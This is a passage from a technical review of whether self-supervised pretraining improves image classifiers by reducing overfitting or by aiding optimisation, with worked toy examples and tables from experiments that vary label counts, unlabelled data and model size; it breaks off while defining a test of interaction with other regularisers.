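Training loss can stay higher if pretraining removes or weakens a feature that the network would otherwise use to fit noise. In an example with the same true weights, $(2,0)$, the two training inputs are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both labels would be 2 without noise, but noise changes them to 2.5 and 1.5. A model with both features fits these noisy labels perfectly with weights $(2,0.5)$. Its excess test error, the expected squared error beyond what noise in new labels causes, is $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

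A model with only $x_1$ has to make the same prediction for both examples. The best prediction is 2, which leaves a mean squared training error of 0.25. But the model's weight on $x_1$ is exactly right, so its excess test error is zero. Without $x_2$ it cannot fit the noise, which is why it has higher training error and lower test error than a model that also uses $x_2$.

Full fine-tuning doesn't remove features outright, but pretraining may leave some of them weak. Suppose pretraining shrinks $x_2$ to a tenth of its size. The table shows the result of 100 steps of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1 and output weights starting at zero.

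| Treatment of $x_2$ | Training loss (mean squared error) | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| A tenth of its size, with the size fixed | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| A tenth of its size, but training can enlarge it | 0.00 | 0.25 |

If the feature's size is fixed, the model fits the noise a hundred times more slowly, because the speed depends on the square of that size. After 100 steps, the model has barely begun to fit it. If training can also enlarge the feature, the protection against overfitting is almost gone by step 100, because the feature's size and its output weight each speed up the other's growth.

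This last case is closest to full fine-tuning, so a weak feature may not stay weak for long. Fine-tuning is more likely to resemble the fixed-size case if training is short or the lower layers learn slowly. It may also resemble that case if the lower layers lost information and recovering it would take coordinated changes in several of them, as Erhan and colleagues suspected for deeper networks.

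Weight decay can make the difference permanent, even when it has the same strength in both runs. With $x_2$ at a tenth of its size, the output weight has to be ten times larger to fit the noise, so its squared penalty is a hundred times larger. Suppose the size of $x_2$ stays fixed and the penalty on the squared output weights has a strength of 0.01. Training to convergence then leaves a mean squared training error of about 0.06 and an excess test error of about 0.06. With $x_2$ at full size, the training error is almost zero, but the excess test error is about 0.25. Again, this depends on the lower layers staying roughly as pretraining left them.

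Selfie trained for a thousand passes over the labelled images, so short training is unlikely to explain its higher training loss. Slow change in the lower layers combined with weight decay could explain it, but Trinh and colleagues didn't measure which features survived fine-tuning.

### When knowledge of the images helps

Suppressing $x_2$ helped only because $x_2$ was unrelated to the label. Suppose instead that the true weights are $(2,0.5)$ and that the labels 2.5 and 1.5 contain no noise. Leaving out $x_2$ still produces a training loss of 0.25, but now it also adds 0.25 to the test error. The training data and the increase in training loss are the same in both cases. We can't tell from unlabelled inputs which case applies, since they contain no information about how labels depend on $x_2$.

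Erhan and colleagues make the same point in terms of probability. Pretraining learns about $P(X)$, the distribution of images, whereas a classifier needs $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given an image. Learning $P(X)$ helps only to the extent that the two are related. They are closely related for handwritten digits, because differences in the strokes account for much of the variation between images and also determine the digit. In medical scans, the largest differences might come from the scanner, and the sign of disease might be a small detail with little effect on the pretraining loss.

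The choice of pretraining task adds further assumptions. A contrastive task with colour distortion rewards features that stay the same when colours change. This should do little harm to a classifier of vehicle types, but it could harm one that distinguishes ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026) formalise this assumption in *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-training with Dependent Samples*. They measure how each alteration of an image changes its features, then keep the $k$ feature directions that change least. Discarding the others loses nothing useful if the correct prediction doesn't depend on them. In a simulation with the digits 0, 1 and 2, they added noise to pixels at the edge of the image and started with 32 features. The directions that changed least gave the best achievable accuracy even when $k$ was small. They also warn that too many kinds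 of alteration can remove useful features. For example, masking every pixel in turn would treat every part of the image as irrelevant.

The method discards directions completely, as does the model with only $x_1$. A fully fine-tuned network could learn to use them again if they helped it fit the training labels. That would protect it from a badly chosen pretraining task, but would also let it fit noise.

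### Learned priors

One way to keep the influence of pretraining throughout fine-tuning is to add it to the loss. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do this with a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights $\mu$. For the encoder weights $w$, training then minimises

$$-\log P(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\mu)^\top(\lambda\Sigma)^{-1}(w-\mu).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ determines how strongly the prior penalizes moving the weights in each direction. To estimate it, the researchers continue pretraining for a while and record how the weights vary. The penalty is smaller in directions where they vary more. The constant $\lambda$ loosens the whole prior, because the pretraining task and the labelled task differ. The researchers choose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out images. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the penalty disappears and pretraining supplies only the starting point,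 as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Unlike the prior over basins, this prior pulls the weights towards its centre, so it can raise training loss even when optimisation is perfect. In the example with two noisy labels, suppose the prior is centred on the true weights $(2,0)$ and its penalty is the squared distance from them. Minimising the sum of this penalty and the mean squared error gives weights of $(2,0.25)$, with training loss and excess test error both about 0.06. The ordinary fit has a training loss of zero and an excess test error of 0.25.

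Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues derived the prior from contrastive pretraining on ImageNet and tested it on several smaller image sets. With 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the prior reduced test error from 36% to 27%. They argued that it aligns the training and test loss surfaces more closely. In support, they showed that test loss rose less when they moved the weights in the directions the prior penalizes least than in random directions.

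Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) re-examined these results in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, using the same pretrained weights and tuning each method separately for every dataset and number of labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of CIFAR-10 images now reached 78% to 82% accuracy, compared with 64% in the original study. With 5 to 300 labelled images per class, learned priors gave little or no benefit on two datasets, 1.5 to 3 points on two others and more than 8 points on a fifth. A simple prior that pulled equally in all directions did about as well as the learned $\Sigma$. The agreement between training and test loss varied too much between small training sets to consistently support the proposed explanation.

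The large CIFAR-10 gain in the original study therefore came mostly from a poorly tuned baseline. Starting from pretrained weights provides most of the benefit there, without an ongoing penalty. The penalty does seem to help on some datasets, but neither study shows that it works by raising training loss.

### Statistical theories of pretraining and fine-tuning

In *On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining*, Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on test loss after pretraining. They compare the trained classifier with the best possible combination of encoder and output layer, and call the difference the excess risk. With probability at least $1-\nu$, it is no more than

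$$C\,\varepsilon^{\beta} + 4G\,\mathfrak{R} + 4B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\nu)}{n}} + 4B\,d + \varepsilon^*.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $G$ limits how steeply the loss can change. The other quantities are as follows:

- $\varepsilon$ is the excess risk on the pretraining task, and $C$ and $\beta$ describe how well success on that task carries over to the labelled one. For masked autoencoders and a simple two-class problem, the researchers prove that $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$.
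- $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how well the output layer could fit random labels using the encoder's features. It is smaller if the features leave less room for overfitting.
- $d$ is the distance between the distributions of the pretraining inputs and the labelled images, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $\varepsilon^*$ is the excess risk that would remain with the best encoder for the pretraining task. It is large if that task favours the wrong features.

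The encoder is the complicated part of the network, and most of the images needed to learn it are unlabelled. The labelled images only have to determine a simple output layer. But the limit can be very loose. Masked autoencoders, for example, pretrain on images with missing patches, which almost never look like complete images. The distance $d$ is therefore close to 1, and its term alone is about four times the largest possible loss.

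Like Bansal and colleagues' bound on memorisation, the theorem also requires a fixed encoder. Deng and colleagues leave the theory of full fine-tuning to future work, but they include full fine-tuning in their experiments. They pretrained masked autoencoders on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 and then used 4,096 labelled images from another dataset, STL-10. One version added an estimate of $\mathfrak{R}$ to the pretraining loss, to discourage features that make random labels easy to fit.

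After full fine-tuning, every version classified all the training images correctly. Test accuracy was 70.8% with ordinary pretraining and 71.5% with the best versions that limited $\mathfrak{R}$, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points across three samples of labelled images. Limiting $\mathfrak{R}$ too strongly reduced test accuracy to 69.6%. The difference is small, but it shows that a change in pretraining can affect generalisation without changing training accuracy. The experiment doesn't show what pretraining adds to training from scratch, because all the networks were pretrained. The researchers reported accuracy rather than training loss, so the networks may have differed in confidence.

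In the same experiment with a frozen encoder, an ordinary weight penalty during pretraining lowered training accuracy from 65.7% to about 58% but slightly raised test accuracy, from 55.3% to 55.9% at the best setting.

An upper limit on error can't establish that pretraining beats training from scratch, because the actual errors may be far below it. Tinati and Tu (2026) instead calculate the error itself for very large samples, in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*. Pretraining uses $m$ unlabelled examples to choose an encoder, and linear regression then fits an output layer to $n$ labelled ones. They let both numbers grow while keeping the ratio $\alpha = m/n$ fixed. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, the excess test error is approximately

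$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2 d_{\text{eff}} + \frac{T}{\alpha}\right).$$

The number $d_{\text{eff}}$ counts the parameters that the labels still have to determine once the encoder is known. $T$ reflects how errors in the encoder affect the final predictions. Training on labels alone gives an excess error of about $\sigma^2 d_{\text{base}}/n$, where $d_{\text{base}}$ counts the parameters of the whole model. Under some further technical conditions, pretraining is better on average when $\alpha$ exceeds

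$$\alpha_0 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T]}{\sigma^2(d_{\text{base}} - d_{\text{eff}})}.$$

In an invented example, the noise variance is 1, the whole model has 100 parameters, the output layer has 10, and the average $T$ is 180. The threshold is two unlabelled examples for each labelled one. With 1,000 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled examples, the excess error is about 0.055 after pretraining and 0.1 without it.

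A textbook result for linear regression is that fitting $d$ parameters to $n$ noisy examples leaves an average squared training error of $\sigma^2(1-d/n)$. With enough unlabelled examples to make the encoder almost perfect, training error in this example is about 0.99 after pretraining and 0.90 without it. Test error, including the noise, is about 1.01 after pretraining and 1.10 without it. The pretrained model fits the training set less closely and predicts better because it has fewer parameters with which to fit noise.

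These calculations assume that the best encoder for the pretraining task contains everything needed for the labelled task, and that the encoder stays fixed. Full fine-tuning makes all 100 parameters adjustable again. If there are enough labels to determine them and training reaches the best fit, the result is the same as with labels alone, so pretraining gives no benefit. With too few labels, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the starting point can affect which one gradient descent finds.

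## Experiments that vary the number of labelled images

If pretraining helps mainly by limiting overfitting, its advantage should shrink as the number of labels grows, because networks overfit less on larger labelled sets. Researchers test this by comparing networks with and without pretraining as they vary the number of labelled images. In most of these experiments, the advantage shrinks. But other things often change along with the number of labels, and the size of the advantage depends on how researchers measure it.

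### Selfie's accuracy at different label budgets

Trinh and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, full-size ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over five random seeds.

| Dataset | Share of labels | From scratch (%) | Pretrained (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 75.9 ± 0.7 | 75.9 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
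| | 8% | 79.3 ± 1.0 | 80.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| | 20% | 88.3 ± 0.3 | 89.1 ± 0.5 | 0.8 |
| | 100% | 95.5 ± 0.2 | 95.7 ± 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 5% | 13.1 ± 0.8 | 18.3 ± 0.1 | 5.2 |
| | 10% | 25.9 ± 0.5 | 30.2 ± 0.5 | 4.3 |
| | 20% | 32.7 ± 0.4 | 33.5 ± 0.2 | 0.8 |
| | 100% | 55.7 ± 0.6 | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, full size | 5% | 35.6 ± 0.7 | 46.7 ± 0.4 | 11.1 |
| | 10% | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 61.9 ± 0.2 | 2.3 |
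| | 20% | 65.7 ± 0.2 | 67.1 ± 0.2 | 1.4 |
| | 100% | 76.9 ± 0.2 | 77.0 ± 0.1 | 0.1 |

On full-size ImageNet, the gain from pretraining falls from 11.1 points with 5% of the labels to 0.1 points with all of them. The 11.1-point gain is far larger than the variation between seeds. The 0.1-point gain is no larger than that variation, and Trinh and colleagues had to tune the pretraining stage further to get it.

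CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this pattern. With 5% of its labels, or 2,500 images, overfitting should be a serious problem, yet pretraining made no difference. One possible reason is that 50,000 small images are too few for this pretraining task. Pretraining gave a gain of 5.2 points with 5% of the labels on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size, but that dataset has 1.2 million images.

The paper reports that pretraining reduced the variation between seeds in almost all experiments, which one might expect from a regulariser. But in the table, the standard deviation fell in only seven of the twelve comparisons, stayed the same in four and rose in one.

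The labelled stage lasted 120,000 steps regardless of the number of labelled images. This is a strength of the design because the network trained from scratch didn't get more gradient steps to catch up when it had more labels.

The experiment's main weakness is that Trinh and colleagues always pretrained on the whole training set, so the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images rose as the number of labels fell. It was 20 to 1 with 5% of the labels and 1 to 1 with all of them. They conclude that pretraining helps most when the ratio is at least 10 to 1, but their results would look the same if only the shortage of labels mattered. The ratio can't be the whole explanation in any case, because the gains at 20 to 1 were 0, 5.2 and 11.1 points on the three datasets.

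### How many labels pretraining saves

Newell and Deng measured the advantage of pretraining by how many labels it saved rather than in accuracy points. They rendered pictures of ten kinds of object, such as chairs, cars and lamps, from three-dimensional models, so they had a practically unlimited supply of labelled images. They could also make the pictures harder to classify by varying texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting. Most of their datasets had 240,000 images, and some had 480,000. They held back 15% of each for validation and testing.

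They compared four pretraining methods:

- A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it.
- Rotation prediction asks the network whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- Contrastive Multiview Coding separates an image's lightness from its colours and trains the network to match the two parts.
- Augmented Multiscale Deep InfoMax matches two altered copies of an image, using features from intermediate layers as well as the final output.

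After pretraining on all the training images, they fine-tuned each network on labelled sets of increasing size. They defined the utility of pretraining with $n$ labels as

$$U(n) = \frac{\hat{n}}{n} - 1,$$

where $\hat{n}$ is the number of labels a network trained from scratch needs to reach the same accuracy. If a pretrained network needs 100 labels to reach an accuracy that otherwise takes 500, the utility is $500/100 - 1 = 4$. Pretraining has then saved four labels for every one used. A utility of zero means that it saved none. If no number of labels would let the network trained from scratch catch up, utility is infinite.

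The researchers considered three possible outcomes. A pretrained network might stay ahead however many labels there were, it might reach the same maximum accuracy with fewer labels, or the two accuracy curves might meet while both were still rising. The third outcome was the most common. For all four methods, utility was high with few labels and fell close to zero before accuracy levelled off.

Newell and Deng infer from this that the benefit of pretraining comes "mainly from better regularization that reduces overfitting". They argue that a benefit from better optimisation should have lasted as the number of labelled images grew.

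However, a falling utility is hard to interpret because utility is the number of extra labels that pretraining is worth divided by the number of labels used. If pretraining were always worth exactly 400 extra labels, utility would still fall from 4 with 100 labels to 0.4 with 1,000 and 0.004 with 100,000.

Accuracy points can also exaggerate how quickly the benefit of pretraining shrinks as labels are added. On full-size ImageNet, Selfie's gain fell from 11.1 points with 5% of the labels to 1.4 with 20%, but extra labels also raise accuracy much more when labels are few. Interpolating between the from-scratch results on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of utility. To match the 46.7% accuracy that the pretrained network reached with 5% of the labels, a network trained from scratch would need about 6.9% of them, which is a utility of 0.38. By the same method, utility is about 0.30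 with 10% of the labels and 0.22 with 20%.

So utility falls by less than half, while the gain in accuracy falls by almost seven-eighths. The number of labels saved rises from about 23,000 to more than 50,000. These estimates are crude, especially the last, because there is no measurement between 20% and 100%. But much of the apparent decline in Selfie's benefit seems to come from the shape of the accuracy curve.

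Newell and Deng's result is good evidence against the version of the optimisation account in which networks trained from scratch get permanently stuck in poor solutions. If that were true, pretrained networks should have stayed ahead with large labelled sets, and they did not. The result is weaker evidence against the version in which training from scratch is slow or erratic when labels are few, because pretraining could solve that problem and still lose its value as the labelled set grows.

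The result isn't quite what one would expect from an ordinary regulariser either. Extra labels were still improving the network trained from scratch when the two curves met. If they did so by reducing overfitting, a regulariser should still have helped at that point and become redundant only when accuracy levelled off. Perhaps the labels had already taught the network whatever it could have learned from pretraining when the curves met.

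### Ten million labelled digits

Erhan and colleagues found that pretraining had a lasting benefit with far more labels. They used InfiniteMNIST, the same stream of 10 million distorted digits they had used to test how much early examples matter. They trained networks with one or three hidden layers, starting from random weights or from weights pretrained with denoising autoencoders or restricted Boltzmann machines. For each network, they chose the width that gave the lowest error on the last million digits, which was 2,000 units with one hidden layer and 1,000 per layer with three.

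During training, each network's error was measured on the next digits in the stream and averaged over blocks of 100,000. This was a form of test error, because the network had not yet trained on those digits. The pretrained networks kept their advantage through all 10 million examples, and if anything it grew.

An ordinary regulariser should help little here, because every example is new. Each gradient step is an unbiased estimate of the step that would lower the expected loss on unseen digits, so fitting the training stream is practically the same task as generalising, and there is almost no gap between training and test error to reduce.

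After training, the researchers also tested two networks, each with one hidden layer, on the 10 million training digits. The pretrained network made fewer errors than the other in every part of the stream. They write that this "fits well with the optimization hypothesis". Among the networks without pretraining, those with three layers did worse than those with one, which also suggests that optimisation was difficult.

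By the test that Erhan and colleagues applied to their 60,000 digits, a lower training error after pretraining counts in favour of optimisation.

They still describe pretraining as a regulariser, though an unusual one. If early examples determine the basin, gradient descent can overfit to them even when the supply of examples is endless. Pretraining prevents this by choosing the basin before supervised training begins. They call this regularisation because it constrains the solution, but it can lower training error if the basin is a good one.

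This makes the account hard to refute with training error alone, because it is consistent with both a higher training error on a small dataset and a lower one on a large dataset. The account also extends the word "regularisation" to what most people would call better optimisation. It would be clearer to say that pretraining narrowed the gap between training and test loss on 60,000 digits and improved the fit on 10 million, and that a good starting point could do both.

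Longer training would test the proposed mechanism. If early examples fix the basin, a network trained from scratch should stay behind a pretrained one however long the stream continues. If it is only learning more slowly, it should eventually catch up, particularly if the learning rate falls towards the end. Erhan and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and stopped at 10 million examples, so slow training remains a possible explanation.

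The type of network may explain why they found a lasting benefit and Newell and Deng did not. Newell and Deng used ResNets, whose residual connections make deep networks easier to train. The older networks had no such connections, so pretraining probably had more room to help. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even in newer networks, pretraining can speed up learning from a nearly endless supply of images.

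### Few labels or many unlabelled images?

Selfie's gains could have come from scarce labels or from plentiful unlabelled images, and finding out which requires an experiment that varies the two separately. Bridge, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning*, using a vision transformer with only 4.8 million weights. They pretrained it to fill in hidden patches of 45,000, 100,000 or 200,000 ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on 250 to 6,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs.

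The labelled task was segmentation, in which the network classifies every pixel as animal, background or ambiguous border. The score is mean intersection over union, which divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover for each class, then averages the results over the classes. The table shows the score out of 100 for a network trained from scratch and the points added by pretraining, averaged over three runs.

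| Labelled images | Score from scratch | Gain from 45,000 unlabelled | Gain from 100,000 | Gain from 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43.7 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| 500 | 47.4 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 53.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 2,000 | 56.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 4,000 | 63.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 6,000 | 65.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The gain shrinks as labels are added in every column, where the number of unlabelled images is fixed, and grows with the number of unlabelled images in every row, where the number of labels is fixed. The ratio of unlabelled images to labels predicts the gain fairly well in some cases. At roughly 100 unlabelled images per label, the three pretraining sets gave gains of 8.2, 8.3 and 7.9 points. At roughly 50 per label, the gains varied more, at 5.4, 7.3 and 4.6 points.

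The saving in labels also shrinks as the label budget grows, but remains substantial. After pretraining on 200,000 images, the network scored 57.1 with 250 labels, about the same as a network trained from scratch on 2,000, which is a utility of about 7. With 2,000 labels it scored 64.7. The network trained from scratch needed between 4,000 and 6,000 labels to match that, a utility between 1 and 2. Scores were still rising at 6,000 labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two networks' scores would eventually meet.

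The number of training steps also changed with the size of the dataset, because Bridge and colleagues always used 100 passes for pretraining and 100 for fine-tuning. The network trained from scratch on 6,000 images therefore took about 24 times as many steps as the one trained on 250, and this alone could have helped it catch up. Networks pretrained on more images also pretrained for more steps.

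Newell and Deng partly avoided this problem in a smaller test of Contrastive Multiview Coding. They cut the unlabelled images from 400,000 to 50,000 but made more passes over them, which kept the number of pretraining steps the same. Utility stayed the same or fell modestly. Their rendered images are much less varied than photographs, so the model may have learned from 50,000 most of what it could have learned from the full set.

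Olerinskiy (2026), in *How Does the Downstream Accuracy of Barlow Twins Scale*, varied only the pretraining set. Barlow Twins trains a network to produce matching features for two altered copies of an image, while keeping the features uncorrelated with each other. Olerinskiy pretrained a small vision transformer on 1,000 to 100,000 images, then froze it and trained linear classifiers on 19 tasks with 1,000 labels each.

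Average accuracy was 33.7% after pretraining on 1,000 images and 39.2% after 100,000. An untrained frozen network reached 24.4%, so the first 1,000 images provided 9.3 of the 14.8 points gained. Extra images helped most with ordinary photographs, where accuracy rose from 21.5% to 31.9%. On tasks such as counting objects or judging their position, it rose only from 27.2% to 29.6%. An untrained frozen network is a weak baseline, and these results can't show how fine-tuned networks would compare with networks trained from scratch.

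### Recent results with few labels and with all of them

*Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole range of labelled-set sizes. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to sort microscope images into ten classes, including normal embryos, dead embryos and several developmental defects. They pretrained it on 135,484 images with SwAV, a method related to contrastive learning. SwAV assigns images to clusters that it learns during training, and the network learns to predict the cluster of one altered copy of an image from another copy.

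The researchers fine-tuned the networks at five learning rates for each number of labelled images. The table gives the mean test accuracy over all five rates and the test accuracy at each network's best rate.

| Share of labels | Scratch, mean (%) | Pretrained, mean (%) | Scratch, best rate (%) | Pretrained, best rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.7 | 70.2 | 50.6 | 71.3 |
| 10% | 61.5 | 77.4 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
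| 20% | 72.2 | 81.7 | 75.5 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 84.6 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| 100% | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 89.4 |

The means exaggerate the benefit of pretraining, because low learning rates hurt the networks trained from scratch more. With 5% of the labels, their accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 50.6% across learning rates, compared with 68.5% to 71.3% for the pretrained networks. Poor optimisation therefore accounts for some of the average difference. Even at the best rates, pretraining added 20.7 points with 5% of the labels, but only 0.8 with half and 0.2 with all of them. The test set has 781 images, so 0.2 points is about two images.

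Lautenschlager and colleagues also froze the lowest layers of the pretrained network during fine-tuning but trained every layer of the network that started from random weights. Freezing those layers might have reduced the pretrained network's accuracy when labels were plentiful. It might also explain why SwAV pretraining on ImageNet photographs alone raised mean accuracy from 45.7% to 58.8% with 5% of the labels but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.2% with all of them. Features learned from everyday photographs may help when labels are scarce but be much less useful than features learned from many labelled embryos.

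When labels are few, pretraining may help for reasons other than reducing overfitting. In *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey*, which used only 4,000 labelled images, the benefit seems to have come from more stable optimisation. But the researchers used the same training settings for both networks, including a learning rate of 0.00005, which may have suited the pretrained weights better.

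The benefit sometimes remains when all the labels are used. With the full set of ImageNet labels, He and colleagues' masked autoencoder raised the accuracy of a large vision transformer from 82.5% to 84.9%. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues also found gains of up to about 2 points for their wider contrastive networks with all the labels. These gains are much larger than Selfie's 0.1 points on the same dataset, so the method and network matter too. A gain with 1.2 million labels could come from better optimisation, but it could also come from less overfitting, since a large transformer can still overfit a dataset of that size.

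Outside image classification, the benefit of pretraining can grow with the number of labels. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, compared ten pretrained models of electrical brain activity with identical models trained from scratch. The average gain rose from 0.4% with 2% of the labelled data to 8.2% with all of it. The researchers suggest the models need enough labels to connect what they learned in pretraining to a particular task. Labelled brain recordings are often scarce, so a model may still overfit considerably when trained on all of them.

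### Pretraining without extra images

Self-pretraining uses only the images that will later have labels, so it can show whether pretraining needs extra data to be useful. El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* They self-pretrained vision transformers on datasets much smaller than ImageNet, such as photographs of cars and sketches. They mainly used methods that fill in hidden patches, including their own SplitMask, which divides an image's patches into two groups and predicts each group from the other.

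Self-supervised pretraining on only the task's own images worked about as well as pretraining on ImageNet on several classification tasks. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes, it detected and outlined objects better than supervised ImageNet pretraining did. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore didn't depend on a large outside collection of images.

El-Nouby and colleagues also found that patch-filling methods worked better with small pretraining sets than methods that compare whole-image features. Olerinskiy points out that this ranking applies to fine-tuning and reverses when a linear classifier uses frozen features.

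Extra images can still help when the target dataset is very small. *Pre-train to Gain* includes a segmentation task with about 1,500 training images. Pretraining on those images alone gave better results than training from scratch, and starting from ImageNet weights gave much better results than either. The pretraining task and the additional data both seem to contribute here.

Several earlier comparisons are also cases of self-pretraining, including Erhan and colleagues' experiments on 60,000 digits, the 100% rows for Selfie and the zebrafish embryos (gains of 0.1 to 0.7 points), and the comparisons on the full ImageNet training set (gains of about 2 points). Self-pretraining also helps transformers that process images as long sequences of pixels, where it improves the fit to the training data.

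A network can learn more from the same images in two stages, self-supervised pretraining followed by training on labels, because labels contain little information about each image. A label from ten equally common classes provides at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and one from a thousand classes at most about 10. A network can often predict the label from a few features and ignore the rest of the image. To fill in hidden patches, it has to learn relationships among many parts of the image, some of which may also help with classification. Learning them could improve generalisation, make the labels easier to fit, or both.

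The self-pretrained network received more training than the one trained from scratch, because SwAV first made 800 passes over the embryo images without labels. This extra training could account for some of the benefit. Newell and Deng note that on COCO, a network trained from scratch for long enough can match one pretrained on ImageNet. A fairer test of the pretraining task would also train networks from scratch with enough extra passes over the labelled images to match the total computation, and would report their training loss as well as their accuracy.

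## Experiments that vary model size and other regularisers

Shrinking the network or adding another regulariser reduces overfitting, as adding labels does, but leaves the labelled set unchanged. If pretraining is itself a regulariser, it should help large networks more than small ones, and it should help less when other regularisers are already in use.

Neither test is decisive. Large networks are harder to train and can learn more from unlabelled images, so they could benefit more from pretraining for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Even if pretraining is a regulariser, its benefit might not shrink when other regularisers are added, because they may prevent different kinds of overfitting. If the benefit does shrink, the cause may still not be regularisation. Augmentation, for example, might teach the network the same features that pretraining would have.

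### Networks with 25 to 800 units per layer

Erhan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with one to three hidden layers and 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 units per layer. Pretraining improved test accuracy at every depth when the layers were large, but lowered it when they were small, especially in shallow networks. The pattern was similar for denoising autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines, and on a second dataset of tiny pictures of triangles and squares.

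They count this among their most compelling evidence for the regularisation account, since a pure aid to optimisation should not make small networks worse.

They also suggest another explanation, that small layers learn the wrong features. Pretraining encourages hidden units to represent the main ways images vary. A small layer can represent only a few of these, which may have little to do with the label.

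An invented example with linear units shows how this could produce the same pattern. Suppose images vary in five independent factors of nearly equal strength, and the label depends only on the fourth strongest. A pretrained layer with three units keeps the three strongest factors, so its output contains no information about the label. Three units with random weights each mix all five factors, and together they recover on average about 60% of the variance in the fourth. With four units, the pretrained layer recovers all of that variance and random units recover about 80%. Pretraining is therefore a worse start than random weights for the smaller layer and a better one for the larger layer, even though the example involves no overfitting.

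Erhan and colleagues propose checking this by measuring how much information each hidden unit carries about the label. If they are right, pretraining should make the most informative unit less informative in small layers and more informative in large ones.

In their InfiniteMNIST experiments, layer size had much the same effect, even though the endless supply of new digits leaves little room for overfitting. This makes overfitting a less likely explanation for the size pattern, and the benefit to large networks probably came from another source, such as better features or easier optimisation.

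### Larger networks

Newell and Deng compared two residual networks, ResNet9 and the much deeper ResNet50, on their hardest set of rendered objects, in which texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting all vary. Utility, the number of labels saved for each label used, was always higher for ResNet50.

This was partly because the larger network did worse than ResNet9 when trained from scratch on few labels, although it did better when there were enough. The larger network may overfit small datasets more, or it may be harder to train on so few images. Test accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

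Utility also rises directly when a network does worse from scratch. Suppose both networks reach 70% accuracy with 500 labels after pretraining, but from scratch the smaller one needs 1,000 labels to reach 70% and the larger one needs 1,500. Their utilities are then 1 and 2.

In this experiment, however, ResNet50 did better than ResNet9 after pretraining, and with Contrastive Multiview Coding this was true even when labels were few. Pretraining may have acted as a regulariser, allowing the larger network to use its extra capacity without overfitting. But the larger network may also have learned better features from the unlabelled images. Because the researchers changed the network's size in both stages, they can't tell whether size mattered more during pretraining or fine-tuning.

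Pretraining didn't harm either of these networks as it did the smallest digit networks. But the vision transformer that Bridge and colleagues describe as small has about 5 million weights, whereas a digit network has about 20,000 with one hidden layer of 25 units and about 1.9 million with three layers of 800. The transformer's gain of up to 13 points from pretraining therefore doesn't contradict the harm to small digit networks. Bridge and colleagues suspect that it was still too small to make full use of more than 100,000 unlabelled images. If so, a larger network would benefit more from pretraining.

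The effect of size also depends on the pretraining task. Li, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, trained two sizes of vision transformer to find objects in COCO photographs and draw boxes around them. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the right objects and placing the boxes accurately. The figures in brackets are differences from the score with random starting weights.

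| Pretraining on ImageNet | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Supervised | 47.9 (−1.0) | 49.3 (−1.4) |
| Contrastive (MoCo v3) | 47.9 (−1.0) | 49.3 (−1.4) |
| Patch-filling (BEiT) | 49.8 (+0.9) | 53.3 (+2.6) |
| Patch-filling (masked autoencoder) | 50.3 (+1.4) | 53.3 (+2.6) |

The larger model gained more from patch-filling than the base model did, but contrastive pretraining hurt it at least as much. The labelled images and detector design were the same, so a greater capacity to overfit can't by itself explain why one kind of pretraining became more useful and the other did not. What the network learned in pretraining must matter too. The comparison between sizes is imperfect because the researchers chose the learning rate and weight decay using only the base model, then reused them for the large one.

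### Weight penalties, dropout and augmentation

A full test of whether another regulariser can replace pretraining needs four networks. One has neither, one has only pretraining, one has only the other regulariser, and one has both. If their test accuracies are $a_0$, $a_P$, $a_R$ and $a_{PR}$, the other regulariser changes the benefit of pretraining by

$$I = (a_{PR} - a_R) - (a_P - a_0).$$

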